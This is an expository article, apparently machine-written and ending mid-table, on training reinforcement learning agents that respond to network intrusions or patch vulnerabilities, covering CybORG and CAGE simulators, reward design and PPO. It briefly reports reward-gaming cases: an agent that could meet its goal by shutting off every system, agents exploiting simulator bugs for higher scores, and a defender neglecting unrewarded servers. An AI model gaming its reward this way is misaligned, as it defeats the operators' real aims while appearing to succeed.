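# Reinforcement learning agents that patch vulnerabilities and respond to intrusions

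## What these agents do and how they are trained

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a number that scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. Researchers use it to build two kinds of agent that defend computer systems. An intrusion-response agent watches a network and chooses actions that contain or remove an attacker. Most of these agents are small programs that learn in simulated networks. A patching agent is a language model that uses tools to read vulnerable code, edit it and test the edit. It is far larger than most intrusion-response agents and works on copies of real source code, kept apart from any live system.

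### From a flaw to a stolen database

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. An intrusion occurs when someone uses that mistake to get in. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) traces an intrusion through a test network of eight machines: two public web servers, a private subnet with a time server and a database server, and an internal subnet with another web server and three workstations. The intruder uses a known flaw in the website software to run commands on a public server. The intruder then guesses a weak password on the time server, takes full control of it, finds database credentials stored there and copies the database's tables. The layout resembles that of the network in the Equifax breach, where one unpatched web server gave attackers access to 48 internal database machines and the records of 147 million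 people.

The defender sees very little of this. The break-in raises a single alert on the web server, much like the alerts for every other malformed request that morning. Later, an administrator's routine health check produces a scan that looks like an intruder's reconnaissance, and a backup job logs in to the time server while the intruder is also logged in. No signal directly shows that a machine is compromised. The defender can isolate a machine from the rest of the network, reboot it, increase its logging, plant a decoy, or wait. Isolating the web server early would have ended the attack, but it would also have disconnected everyone using the site.

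Containing an intrusion does not remove the flaw in the software. A machine restored from a clean image still has the same vulnerable software unless someone has changed the image. Removing the flaw takes a patch, an edit to the code that corrects the mistake and leaves the rest of the program working. A patch alone is not enough either, because an intruder who already has the database password no longer needs the flaw. Responding to the intrusion is more urgent than patching because an intrusion crosses a network in minutes (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*). Every response also has a downside, whether or not the machine was compromised.

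### Learning from reward

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard vocabulary. The agent is the program that decides. The environment is everything else: the machines, the attacker and the ordinary users. The defender is called the "blue" agent and the attacker the "red" agent, while scripted "green" agents imitate the ordinary users. At each step the agent chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. In Du and Kiekintveld's network, an episode lasts 100 steps of five seconds, or about eight minutes.

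Nobody labels the right action at each step. The agent has only the rewards, and it may have to accept a bad one now to avoid worse ones later. Training therefore aims at the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with distant ones counted for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $r_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that arrives $k+1$ steps from now, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) sets $\gamma$ to 0.99, a common choice. At that value, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much.

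Designers set an agent's priorities through the reward. In Hicks and colleagues' example, the agent loses 2 points when a host (a machine on the network) is compromised, loses 1 point for restoring a host, and gains 0.1 for not intervening. Suppose a server may be compromised, ten steps remain, the 2-point penalty recurs at every step, a restore works at once, and the attacker does not come back. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, an agent that waits loses about 18 points if the server is compromised and gains about 1 if it is clean, while an agent that restores the server loses about 0.1 in both cases. The best policy therefore restores the server whenever the chance of compromise exceeds roughly 6%. If the penalty for restoring were 5 points instead of 1, that threshold would be about 27%. The reward values thus determine when the agent interrupts people's work, even though the designer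 never wrote a rule for it.

A poorly designed reward function can produce absurd behavior. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report by Georgetown University's CSET and the Alan Turing Institute, gives the extreme example of an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems. The agent can meet that goal by switching all the systems off.

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the formal model for acting on incomplete information. Hicks and colleagues write it as $(S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$.

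| Symbol | Meaning | On a network |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states | The true condition of every machine and account, including which ones the attacker controls |
| $A$ | The possible actions | Isolate the web server, restore the time server, wait, and so on |
| $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | The probability of each next state, given the present state and action | How likely the attacker is to reach the database next, given the present foothold and the defender's response |
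| $R$ | The possible rewards | The points for compromised hosts, costly responses and undisturbed service |
| $\Omega$ | The possible observations | Every combination of alerts and machine statuses that the monitoring can show |
| $O(o \mid s, a)$ | The probability of each observation, given the state and action | How often a compromised server raises an alert, and how often a healthy one raises a false alarm |
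| $\gamma$ | The discount factor | How much a database theft later in the episode weighs against a dropped user session now |

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees the state itself, as a chess player sees the board, so $\Omega$ and $O$ are unnecessary. A network defender never sees the whole state. A single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of it, so designers reduce the network to a short list of numbers, sometimes one bit per host for whether anything has detected a compromise. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A five-second snapshot of alerts rarely contains enough information to satisfy this assumption, and Hicks and colleagues advise designers to get as close as realistic monitoring allows.

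The attacker's behavior is part of $P$. A policy trained against one scripted attacker has learned that attacker's probabilities, which may not hold for another. Hicks and colleagues think the main bottleneck in this field is translating a real network into the seven items in the table above, rather than the learning algorithm.

### Small policies and language models

An intrusion-response agent typically chooses its actions from a fixed list. In the second CAGE challenge, a public contest for agents that defend a simulated network, the agent received 62 observations covering 13 computers and had 158 possible actions. The winning agent chose from only 36 of them. Its neural networks had 20,938 parameters in total by CSET's count, compared with 8.2 million in the Go program AlphaGo.

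Policies this small are quick to train, but they work from limited information. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that improves a policy through small, limited changes. Training lasts 500,000 steps, or 2,500 practice intrusions of 200 steps each. Most evidence about an incident is text, such as log files, and *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) notes that someone must first map it to numbers. The policy cannot use anything that mapping leaves out.

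A patching agent acts by writing text, such as a command to search the code, a changed line or an instruction to rebuild the program, rather than by choosing from a list of actions. In *AgenticRepair* (2026), each agent starts with a description of the vulnerability and the whole code repository at the version where the flaw occurs. The description includes a report from a sanitizer, a tool built into a test version of the program to flag illegal memory use as it happens. The agent also has scripts that build the program and run a proof-of-concept input, which shows that the vulnerability is present by triggering it.

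In reinforcement learning terms, the observation is the crash report, the file on screen or the output of the last command, and an episode is one attempt to patch one vulnerability. The reward can come from running the patched program, for instance by checking whether the proof-of-concept input still crashes it and whether its ordinary tests still pass.

Most agents that respond to incidents are small policies, but Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, built a reinforcement learning environment for language models that do this job. *Ask the Expert* (2026) uses a language model during training but deploys only a small policy, citing the delay before each of the language model's answers and the danger of letting one act inside the network's trust boundary.

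Not all AI tools that repair code get their skill from reinforcement learning on security tasks. *AgenticRepair* credits its results to the information it gathers for the model about the program's structure, runtime behavior and change history. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) borrows the idea of learning from test results, but uses it to improve the instructions, tools and helper agents around the model without changing the model's weights. Readers therefore cannot tell from a vendor's phrase such as "AI-powered defense" how a product learned, or whether it learned from reward.

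### Why they practice on copies

Response agents learn by trial and error, which is impractical on a working network. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and *Ask the Expert* warns that it would badly degrade service for normal users before it learned anything. At one action every five seconds, half a million training steps would also take 29 days without a pause, and no organization can supply the 2,500 real intrusions needed to fill them. A simulator runs through the same steps quickly and can start over after every mistake.

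Some researchers use more realistic settings. Du and Kiekintveld train their defender on running machines with real software and call the setting an "operational network", but they built the network for the experiment and scripted both its attackers and its users. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested learned responders on virtual machines against an automated attacker. The remaining differences between such settings and a production network are called the sim-to-real gap, and they can make a policy perform worse in deployment than in training.

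Patching agents train in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that contain a copy of the code and everything needed to build it. The agent has to run a program that its edits may have broken and give the program an input meant to make it fail, which would be too risky on a live server. Training also requires many attempts at the same flaw from the same starting point.

Such sandboxes take a lot of work to prepare, and some agents are trained without them. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) notes that collections of real vulnerabilities mostly lack build environments and tests on the scale that training requires, and it computes its reward without running the code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends running the patch wherever tests exist and scoring its similarity to a known fix only where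 they do not. This order seems right, because a patch can closely resemble the correct one and still leave the vulnerability open.

### Playbooks, the automation already in use

Automatic response does not require learning. Many organizations run SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which carries out playbooks. These are procedures that people write in advance and that start when a matching alert arrives. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian government, gives the example of isolating the source of a security event. The practitioner edition, of the same title and year, adds blocking traffic and revoking credentials. According to Rice and colleagues, playbooks in production already isolate machines or reinstall them from an image with no person involved.

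Existing security platforms can already disconnect a machine without asking anyone, and the practitioners' guidance warns that a badly configured one may mistake normal behavior for an attack and disrupt services. A playbook differs from a trained agent in that its author chose the response and a colleague can read it, but it handles unforeseen cases poorly. *IC-SECURE* (2023) describes analysts who write playbooks by hand, must revise them whenever new security tools arrive, and may still find them useless against a novel alert. Bridges (2022), in *Testing SOAR Tools in Use*, tested six commercial products with 24 participants. The tools made the work more efficient, but the results depended heavily on how each security team configured them, and senior participants preferred a balance between automation and help with their own decisions.

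A learned policy might handle unforeseen situations better, because it evaluates each one instead of waiting for a match. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production whose response policy was learned by reinforcement learning. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues had found no operational deployment of autonomous cyber defense. A company could still be running such a defender without disclosing it.

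### Where the two kinds of agent came from

In 2016 DARPA, the US defense research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which computers attacked and defended one another with no human help. Lohn and colleagues note that the competitors used almost no machine learning, although AlphaGo beat the human world champion at Go that same year. As late as 2020, one of the most advanced reinforcement learning tools for security available online was an undergraduate's thesis project. Training environments arrived in 2021, including CybORG from Australia's defense science agency, FARLAND from MITRE and the US National Security Agency, and Microsoft's CyberBattleSim. The CAGE contests, announced that August and run on CybORG, gave researchers a common task for comparing defenders.

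Patching agents grew out of research on automatic program repair. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) describes two early systems that used reinforcement learning to repair vulnerabilities. SecRepair used PPO to tune the code-writing model CodeGen2. Vul-R2 used examples to train a model to reason about flaws in C and C++ code, then trained it further with rewards for its patches.

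DARPA returned to the subject with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities on their own. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the winning team, describes the system that won in August 2025. It combined language models with older methods of program analysis such as directed fuzzing, which automatically generates test inputs aimed at a chosen part of a program.

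## The simulated networks used for training

A simulated network for training a defender consists of machines grouped into subnets, a scripted attacker, usually some simulated users, the defender, and a clock that determines when each of them acts. Machines within a subnet can reach one another directly, but firewalls restrict traffic between subnets. An attacker targeting a server deep inside the network therefore has to take over other machines first, which gives the defender time to detect the attack.

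CybORG (the Cyber Operations Research Gym), the simulator behind the CAGE contests, keeps a record of each machine's ports, processes, files and user sessions, and updates these records as the two sides act. It doesn't run actual operating systems or web servers. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) explains that every action has preconditions and effects. For example, an exploit needs a reachable machine with a vulnerable service, and gives the attacker a new session on that machine. Each agent then receives only the information its own tools could have revealed. A wrapper, a thin layer of code around the simulator, turns that information into the row of numbers that a neural network takes as input.

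### CAGE 2: one defender, 13 machines

Most papers that use CybORG use the second contest, from 2022. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes its setting as a small enterprise network that supports a factory. The user subnet has five noncritical machines. The enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own machine. The operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs to operate. The attacker starts every episode with full control of one user machine, and the defender can never remove it from that machine. Contest episodes last 30, 50 or 100 steps.

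To do damage, the attacker has to discover the machines on a subnet, list the services on one of them, exploit a vulnerability, gain full control ("root" access), and disrupt the operational server once it gets there. Kiely and colleagues scripted three attackers. B-line is given the layout in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without the layout and tries to take over each subnet before entering the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender can leave a healthy network alone.

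The defender can sleep, monitor the whole network, analyze one machine closely, plant one of eight kinds of decoy service, remove an attacker who has only ordinary user rights, or restore a machine to a clean state. Restoring works even against an attacker with root access, but it is the only one of these actions that directly deducts points. Counting each kind of decoy separately, eleven actions need a target machine, which makes 143 choices on 13 machines, and sleeping and monitoring bring the total to 145. CSET's count of 158, given earlier, is 13 higher, which would fit one more action per machine.

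Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, give the size of the observation as 52 bits, four for each machine. The developer guide by Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, a corrected version of the simulator, lists the only five patterns that those four bits can form:

| Bits | What they tell the defender about a machine |
|---|---|
| 0000 | No activity detected |
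| 1000 | Scan detected |
| 1011 | Exploit detected in the previous step |
| 0011 | Exploit detected in an earlier step |
| 0010 | The defender has used Remove here, successfully or not |

Suppose the attacker controls a user machine and has just listed the services on an enterprise server. The server's bits are 1000, and the defender decides to wait. Both sides choose their actions before the state changes, without seeing each other's choice. The attacker picks an exploit. The simulator checks that the exploit fits a real service and has not hit a decoy, then gives the attacker a session, usually with ordinary rights. Monitor runs automatically after every step and has a 95% chance of detecting most exploits. If it detects this one, the server's bits change to 1011, and the defender receives them with the reward for the step.

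The defender can now react, but the attacker tries to escalate to root in the same step, so the simulator needs a rule for which action prevails. According to the guide, escalation beats Remove, the response with the smaller penalty, but Restore beats escalation and clears the machine. A defender facing an attacker this quick has reason to accept Restore's larger penalty or to plant decoys in advance. That incentive comes partly from the tie-breaking rule. On a real network, the result would depend on which command finished first.

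Emerson and colleagues found several bugs in the original CAGE 2 code. Only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine, the defender's observation missed many attacks on some hosts, and the Remove action reported success whether or not it had worked. An agent could earn a better score by adapting to these bugs, so scores from the original and corrected code do not measure quite the same thing.

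### CAGE 4: five defenders and a mission

The fourth contest, officially described in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, opened in February 2024. TTCP (The Technical Cooperation Program) is a research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the scenario, an invented country patrols its border with drones, and a hostile neighbor attacks the base that coordinates them. The base has two deployed networks, each with a restricted zone and an operational zone. Headquarters has three more zones, and the contractor that controls the drones has one. Every zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, for a total of 32 to 128 machines across the network. The simulator picks new numbers for each episode, so a defender cannot simply memorize one layout.

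Four defenders each guard one deployed zone, and a fifth guards all of headquarters. Nobody defends the contractor's network, where the attacker starts and always keeps a foothold. Each defender sees alerts only from its own zones, but all five receive the same reward. Some can send each other eight-bit messages. Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, tried several kinds of message and found no significant benefit from any.

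A defender with one zone receives 92 numbers: one for the mission phase, 27 for which subnets it can and should reach, 32 for its machines and 32 for incoming messages. The headquarters defender receives 210. Each zone has 16 slots for machines, with two bits per slot, one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious connection. Empty slots stay at zero.

An episode lasts 500 steps, or ticks, and has three mission phases. In the first phase, every zone has the same low priority. The second phase is a mission run from the first deployed network, and the third is a mission run from the second. While a mission is active, its operational zone is supposed to disconnect from everything else, and the defenders' penalty when a user cannot work there is ten times as large as before. A response that was acceptable early in the episode can therefore be a bad mistake later.

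In CAGE 4, simulated users matter more than the attacker's mere presence. Every machine has one, which at each tick may do local work or try to reach a service. The defenders lose points when the user fails, whether the attacker or a defender's own Restore action caused the failure. Users also open phishing emails, which can let in a new attacker, and each user action has a 1% chance of raising a false alert. Sixty users active at every tick would raise about 300 false alerts in an episode.

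Actions take different amounts of time. Blocking traffic to a zone takes one tick, analyzing a machine or planting a decoy takes two, Remove takes three, and Restore takes five, during which the defender can do nothing else. The attacker needs one tick for a scan that has a 75% chance of raising an alert, or three ticks for one with a 25% chance. An exploit then takes four ticks and escalation takes two, so an attacker who uses the faster scan can have root access seven ticks after picking a target.

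These durations can interfere with an agent's learning. Rice and colleagues found that CybORG silently discards any order sent to a defender that is still busy, and the official observation does not show that the defender is busy. If the discarded order was a Restore, the team still receives the penalty for it. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, withheld new observations from a defender until its current action had finished, so that the agent would not learn from the apparent results of actions that never took place.

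### The other training environments

CybORG's competitors differ mostly in their intended purpose. Yawning Titan, from a British defense research program, represents a network as a graph of nodes, each with a vulnerability score and a flag showing whether it is compromised. In the setup that Bates and colleagues used, the attacker either attacks the next node or does nothing, and the defender can scan, restore a node and, in some runs, plant a decoy. Researchers can use it to try out a new type of defender with few resources. PrimAITE, from the same program, adds more realistic attacker techniques and patterns of normal activity on each node.

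FARLAND trains only defenders. According to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026), it can raise the difficulty in stages and lets the defender reconfigure the network. Hicks and colleagues add that its attacker can manipulate what the defender observes. They class CyberBattleSim as a penetration-testing environment, where the learning agent is the attacker. Cyberwheel's developers first tried to extend CAGE 2 but gave up, partly because its network layout was hard to change, its attackers were weak, it contained leftover code that did nothing, and its observation format scaled badly.

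| Environment | Scale | Realism | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan | Adjustable; 2 to 50 nodes in Bates and colleagues' tests | Low: abstract nodes and links | Quick trials of defender designs |
| CyberBattleSim | Depends on the scenario | Low: abstract simulation | Training attackers |
| CAGE 2 | 13 machines | Medium: services, exploits and access rights, in a fixed layout | Comparing single defenders |
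| CAGE 4 | 32 to 128 machines | Medium: adds users, false alerts and action durations | Comparing teams of defenders |
| PrimAITE | Adjustable | Medium: normal and hostile activity set for each node | Training defenders for transfer to real systems |
| FARLAND | Adjustable | Varies as training progresses | Training defenders in stages |
| Cyberwheel | Adjustable | Higher: alerts modeled on existing detection tools, with an emulator | Training on networks closer to real ones |

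Only the CAGE scenarios in this table come with a standard task that everyone attempts, and they are probably popular more for that task than for their realism. Researchers who build their own network in Yawning Titan or Cyberwheel can match it to their problem, but they can't compare their results with anyone else's.

### Simulation and emulation

Every environment described so far can run as a simulation, in which a program computes what an attack would do. An emulation instead runs the attacker's tools against real operating systems and services on virtual machines, so its designer does not have to guess how, for example, a web server reacts to a malformed request.

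The main drawback of emulation is that it is slow. Bates and colleagues trained their CAGE 2 agents for 2.5 million steps per run and did 25 runs for each reward function. At Du and Kiekintveld's pace of five seconds per step, a single run on real machines would take 145 days. Someone also has to build the machines, keep them working and reset them after each episode.

A detailed simulator can also be slow. Rigoni and colleagues needed about 30 hours for one CAGE 4 training run on a laptop processor, mostly to simulate the network rather than adjust the agent. Bates and colleagues' experiments took about 1,478 processor days in total. To reduce computing time, Emerson and colleagues wrote MiniCAGE, a stripped-down CAGE 2 that ran up to about 950 times faster when they simulated many networks at once. They tested three scripted defenders against two attackers in both versions, and the scores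 matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that MiniCAGE reproduces CAGE 2, but not that either simulator behaves like a company's network.

Emulation can provide a second check on a simulator. CybORG has an emulator that runs on rented Amazon servers, and *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) reports that CybORG's developers used it to confirm that actions, observations and state changes matched the simulator's. But Cyberwheel's developers complained that the CAGE 2 version lacked an emulator, so people using that version may not be able to repeat the check.

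Several groups have tried to combine the benefits of simulation and emulation. *CyGIL* (2021) presents what may have been the earliest environment to train agents on an emulated network with professional attack-emulation tools. In *AI vs. AI*, Miles describes CAESAR, a paired British simulator and emulator. Its designers based the simulator's actions on the commands that real security software offers attackers and defenders. Agents train in the simulator and then move to the emulator, an approach Miles puts at more than 1,000 times faster than training on a real system. The time saved depends on how closely the simulator matches the emulator, because agents do nearly all their learning in the simulator.

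### Where a simulator departs from a real network

In November 2025, Hicks and colleagues ran an online workshop for 25 specialists from universities, industry and government who had built or used such environments. The workshop produced a framework that divides the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualization gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, while the modeling gap is the difference between the network used for training and the observations, actions and rewards that a reinforcement learning agent needs. Training on a live production network with real users and attackers would eliminate the virtualization gap but would not narrow the modeling gap.

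CAGE 2's attackers illustrate the virtualization gap. B-line always reaches the operational server first, so it never touches the other three machines in that subnet. A defender trained only against B-line gets no practice in protecting those machines, and its score does not reveal this. Likewise, if a simulator has no realistic users, a defender can learn to stop attacks by methods that would also stop users from working. Hicks and colleagues recommend attackers that vary or learn, and simulated users based on logs from real networks.

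Of the four parts of the modeling gap, Hicks and colleagues consider only time an open problem. On a real network, hundreds of processes run at once without taking turns, but a simulator has to divide this activity into steps. Bates and colleagues show that this can lose information. If the attacker compromises a third node and the defender restores it within the same step, the observation and reward at the end of the step both record only two compromised nodes. An agent that lets attackers in and then removes them therefore looks the same as one that keeps them out. To distinguish the two, Bates and colleagues count compromised nodes during the step as well as after it. Dividing training into episodes also distorts time, because a real network does not reset after 100 steps and some intruders wait for months before they act.

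The simulator tracks which machines the attacker controls, and a careless designer may include this in the defender's observations. The workshop called such information "magic". No monitoring product can provide it, so the policy depends on an input that will not exist after deployment. Cyberwheel avoids the problem by building its observations from the output of existing detection tools. Designers can also give the defender too little information. Four bits per machine is far less than a human analyst with access to the logs would know.

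The designer of a simulated network has to decide how detailed the agent's actions should be. In CAGE 2, Restore is a single action, while an administrator would have to decide which backup to use, when to take the machine offline and what to do about its users. Listing all those options separately would make the policy much harder to train, but an agent trained without them cannot learn to choose among them.

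CAGE 2's reward function gives the same penalty for restoring a spare workstation as for restoring the operational server, although interrupting the server would presumably do the factory more harm. The penalty therefore doesn't train an agent to avoid one interruption more than the other.

The framework is based on practitioners' experience. The workshop did not measure how much each part of the gap reduces performance, so designers cannot use its findings to decide which part to fix first. Hicks and colleagues warn against adding detail for its own sake, because a moderately realistic custom simulator may contain a lot of needless complexity and still get the real problem wrong. They advise starting with the smallest version of the problem that keeps its essential decisions and checking it against real software before enlarging it.

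### Adding Patch and Isolate to CAGE 2

*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) revises the actions available to the defender in CAGE 2. The defender could not update vulnerable software or unplug a machine, both of which human operators do routinely, so the group, led from the Royal Military College of Canada, added Patch, Isolate and Unisolate. They removed the decoys, which they considered part of a network's permanent setup, and the Monitor action, which runs after every step anyway. This left six kinds of action.

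Patch is one of the actions the defender can choose in this simulator. It raises a chosen machine's patch score by 0.3 but doesn't edit any code, which a patching agent would do. The score starts at 0, cannot exceed 1, and is the probability that an attempt to exploit the machine or escalate privileges on it will fail. Each such attempt lowers the score by 0.35. After one Patch, the attacker's next attempt has a 30% chance of failing, and the score then returns to 0. After three in a row, the next three attempts have a 90%, 55% and 20% chance of failing before the score returns to 0.

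Tholl and colleagues made the score fall to represent the attacker's reconnaissance and to stop the defender from relying on Patch indefinitely. In reality, a correct patch closes its flaw for good, and an attacker has to find another one. An agent trained with these numbers may therefore learn to repeatedly patch a machine under attack, which would make little sense for an administrator who has already installed the update.

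The Isolate action is more realistic. It cuts a machine off from all others, so attacks to or from it fail. The defender pays a penalty that is larger for more important machines. The attacker's session survives the isolation, and the attack can continue if the defender reconnects the machine without first using Remove or Restore. The agent therefore has to learn a sequence of isolating, cleaning and reconnecting. To make that possible, Tholl and colleagues added each machine's patch score and isolation status to the observation, along with the number of isolated and compromised machines.

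They then trained a PPO agent ten times in the original environment and ten times in the modified one. In both, it settled on policies they judged about equally good. The extra actions therefore did not make the task too hard to learn, even though more choices usually slow training. The comparison does not establish that a defender with Patch and Isolate protects a network better, because the group changed the observations and the scale of the rewards along with the actions. The attacker and defender also still acted in strict sequence, and all the training and testing took place inside the simulator.

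## How intrusion-response agents learn

The defender's neural network turns each observation into a probability for every available action. Before training, those probabilities are nearly equal. In each round of training, the defender plays a batch of episodes, then the training algorithm estimates which actions turned out better than expected and adjusts the network to make them more likely.

### One round of training

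Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, describe the training procedure for CAGE 2. Each round consists of 100 episodes of 100 steps. At every step, the defender samples an action from its current policy, and the program saves the network's input, the action, the probability of that action, the reward and the next input. After 10,000 steps, it uses these records to update the network, discards them and starts the next round with the new policy. A training run has 400 rounds, or 4 million steps.

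The defender draws its actions at random, so it sometimes tries ones that currently look poor. If its action probabilities became very uneven early on, it would rarely discover a better response. Both *Ask the Expert* and Dudman and Bull therefore add a small bonus to the training objective for keeping the probabilities spread out.

Deciding which actions deserve credit is harder. Suppose the defender restores a server and loses 5 points over the rest of the episode. That result is good if the usual loss from such a situation is 8 points, but bad if it is 2. Most of these programs therefore train a second network, the critic, to predict the total score for the rest of the episode from the current observation. The action's advantage is the actual total minus the predicted one, so it is +3 if the critic predicted a loss of 8. A single episode is weak evidence because the attacker may have been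 unlucky, but over thousands of records, a better action will usually have a positive advantage.

### How PPO limits each update

In 2023, Nyberg and Johnson, in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, trained a defender with PPO, the algorithm behind most of the agents in this field. Its objective is essentially:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

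Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action at step $t$, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2.

Suppose the old policy restored a certain server 10% of the time, and those restores had a positive advantage. Making a restore more likely raises the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, which is a probability of 12%, and a larger change adds nothing. If the advantage was negative, making a restore less likely raises the objective until the probability falls to 8%. Moving from 10% to 50% would take about nine rounds at 20% per round. Because of the minimum in the formula, clipping does not apply when an update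 has moved the wrong way, such as by making a good action less likely, so the algorithm can correct the mistake in full.

PPO limits how much each update can change the policy because the records come from the old policy and contain little evidence about how a very different one would perform. Le and Stadler also train on each batch ten times, so without a limit a few lucky episodes could change the policy a great deal. The limit applies only to how fast the policy changes during training, so the finished agent could still restore every machine on the network if doing so earns the most reward.

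### The CAGE 2 reward

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* states the CAGE 2 reward in one line:

$$r_t = -0.1\,(\text{hosts}_t - 1) - \text{servers}_t - \text{restore}_t - 10\,\text{impact}_t$$

The first two terms count the ordinary hosts and the servers that the attacker controls. The restore term is 1 if the defender used Restore in that step, and the impact term is 1 if the attacker disrupted a service. Subtracting 1 from the number of hosts cancels out the user machine that the attacker always keeps, so the best possible reward is 0.

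Suppose the attacker controls three hosts, one of which is a server. If the defender leaves the server alone, it loses 0.1 × 2 + 1 = 1.2 points per step. If it restores the server, it loses 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 points in the first step, because restoring carries a 1-point penalty and Le and Stadler's model of CAGE 2 still counts the machines that were compromised before the defender acted. After that, it loses 0.2 points per step for the two remaining hosts.

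| Steps elapsed | Total cost of leaving the server | Total cost of restoring it at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

From the third step on, restoring the server therefore loses fewer points in total than doing nothing, assuming that the restore works immediately and the attacker does not come back. If the attacker retook the server after one clean step every time, restoring it repeatedly would lose an average of 1.2 points per step, the same as doing nothing. The example also leaves out the chance that the attacker will use the server to reach the operational server, where each disruption loses 10 points. That risk makes an early restore more attractive.

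By the same arithmetic, the defender has little incentive to restore a user machine. The defender loses only 0.1 points for each step the machine is compromised, so a restore improves the score only from the twelfth step. Bates and colleagues object that user machines are the attacker's route to everything else, and that leaving them compromised keeps the attacker closer to the operational server. They also point out that a compromised operational server carries the same 1-point penalty as a compromised enterprise server, although an attacker on the operational server is one action away from the 10-point disruption. Published accounts differ on the penalty for each ordinary host in the operational subnet, which Le and Stadler list as 1 point and Bates and colleagues as 0.1.

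The formula leaves out much of what an organization would care about. A restore deducts 1 point however inconvenient its timing, and stolen data carries no penalty. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* adds three servers to the CAGE 2 network, for a database, a website and user logins, and deliberately excludes them from the reward. A PPO agent trained on that reward protected the operational server but did not defend the extra servers, which fared about as badly as they did under a defender that only monitored the network. The paper then adjusts the trained policy to operators' priorities, but the designers first had to know what the reward was missing.

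Nyberg and Johnson's defender can switch on defensive measures in a graph of possible attack steps. It receives a penalty for each measure at every time step the measure stays on, and a single large penalty for each captured target. The recurring penalty suits a response such as blocking a service, which inconveniences people until someone reverses it, while CAGE 2's one-time penalty for disruption better suits a quick restart.

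### Dense and sparse rewards

CAGE 2's reward is dense, so the agent gets graded feedback at nearly every step. A sparse reward is nonzero in only one or two kinds of situation. Designers usually prefer dense rewards because an agent can learn from them faster, but each extra term is another value they could set wrongly. Bates and colleagues compared five reward schemes in Yawning Titan and four in MiniCAGE, the fast version of CAGE 2.

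Each trained agent ran for 1,000 test episodes. In Yawning Titan, the networks were simple chains of 2 to 50 nodes, and the attacker tried to advance in 90% of steps. The results below are for PPO agents. Each score is the number of compromised machines per step, including any that the defender cleaned before the step ended, so lower is better.

| Reward | What it pays | Yawning Titan, average | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% | Operational server disruptions per MiniCAGE episode |
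|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 while the network is clean | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker wins outright | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
| Sparse positive and negative | Both of the above | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Dense | −1 per compromised node | 6.29 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
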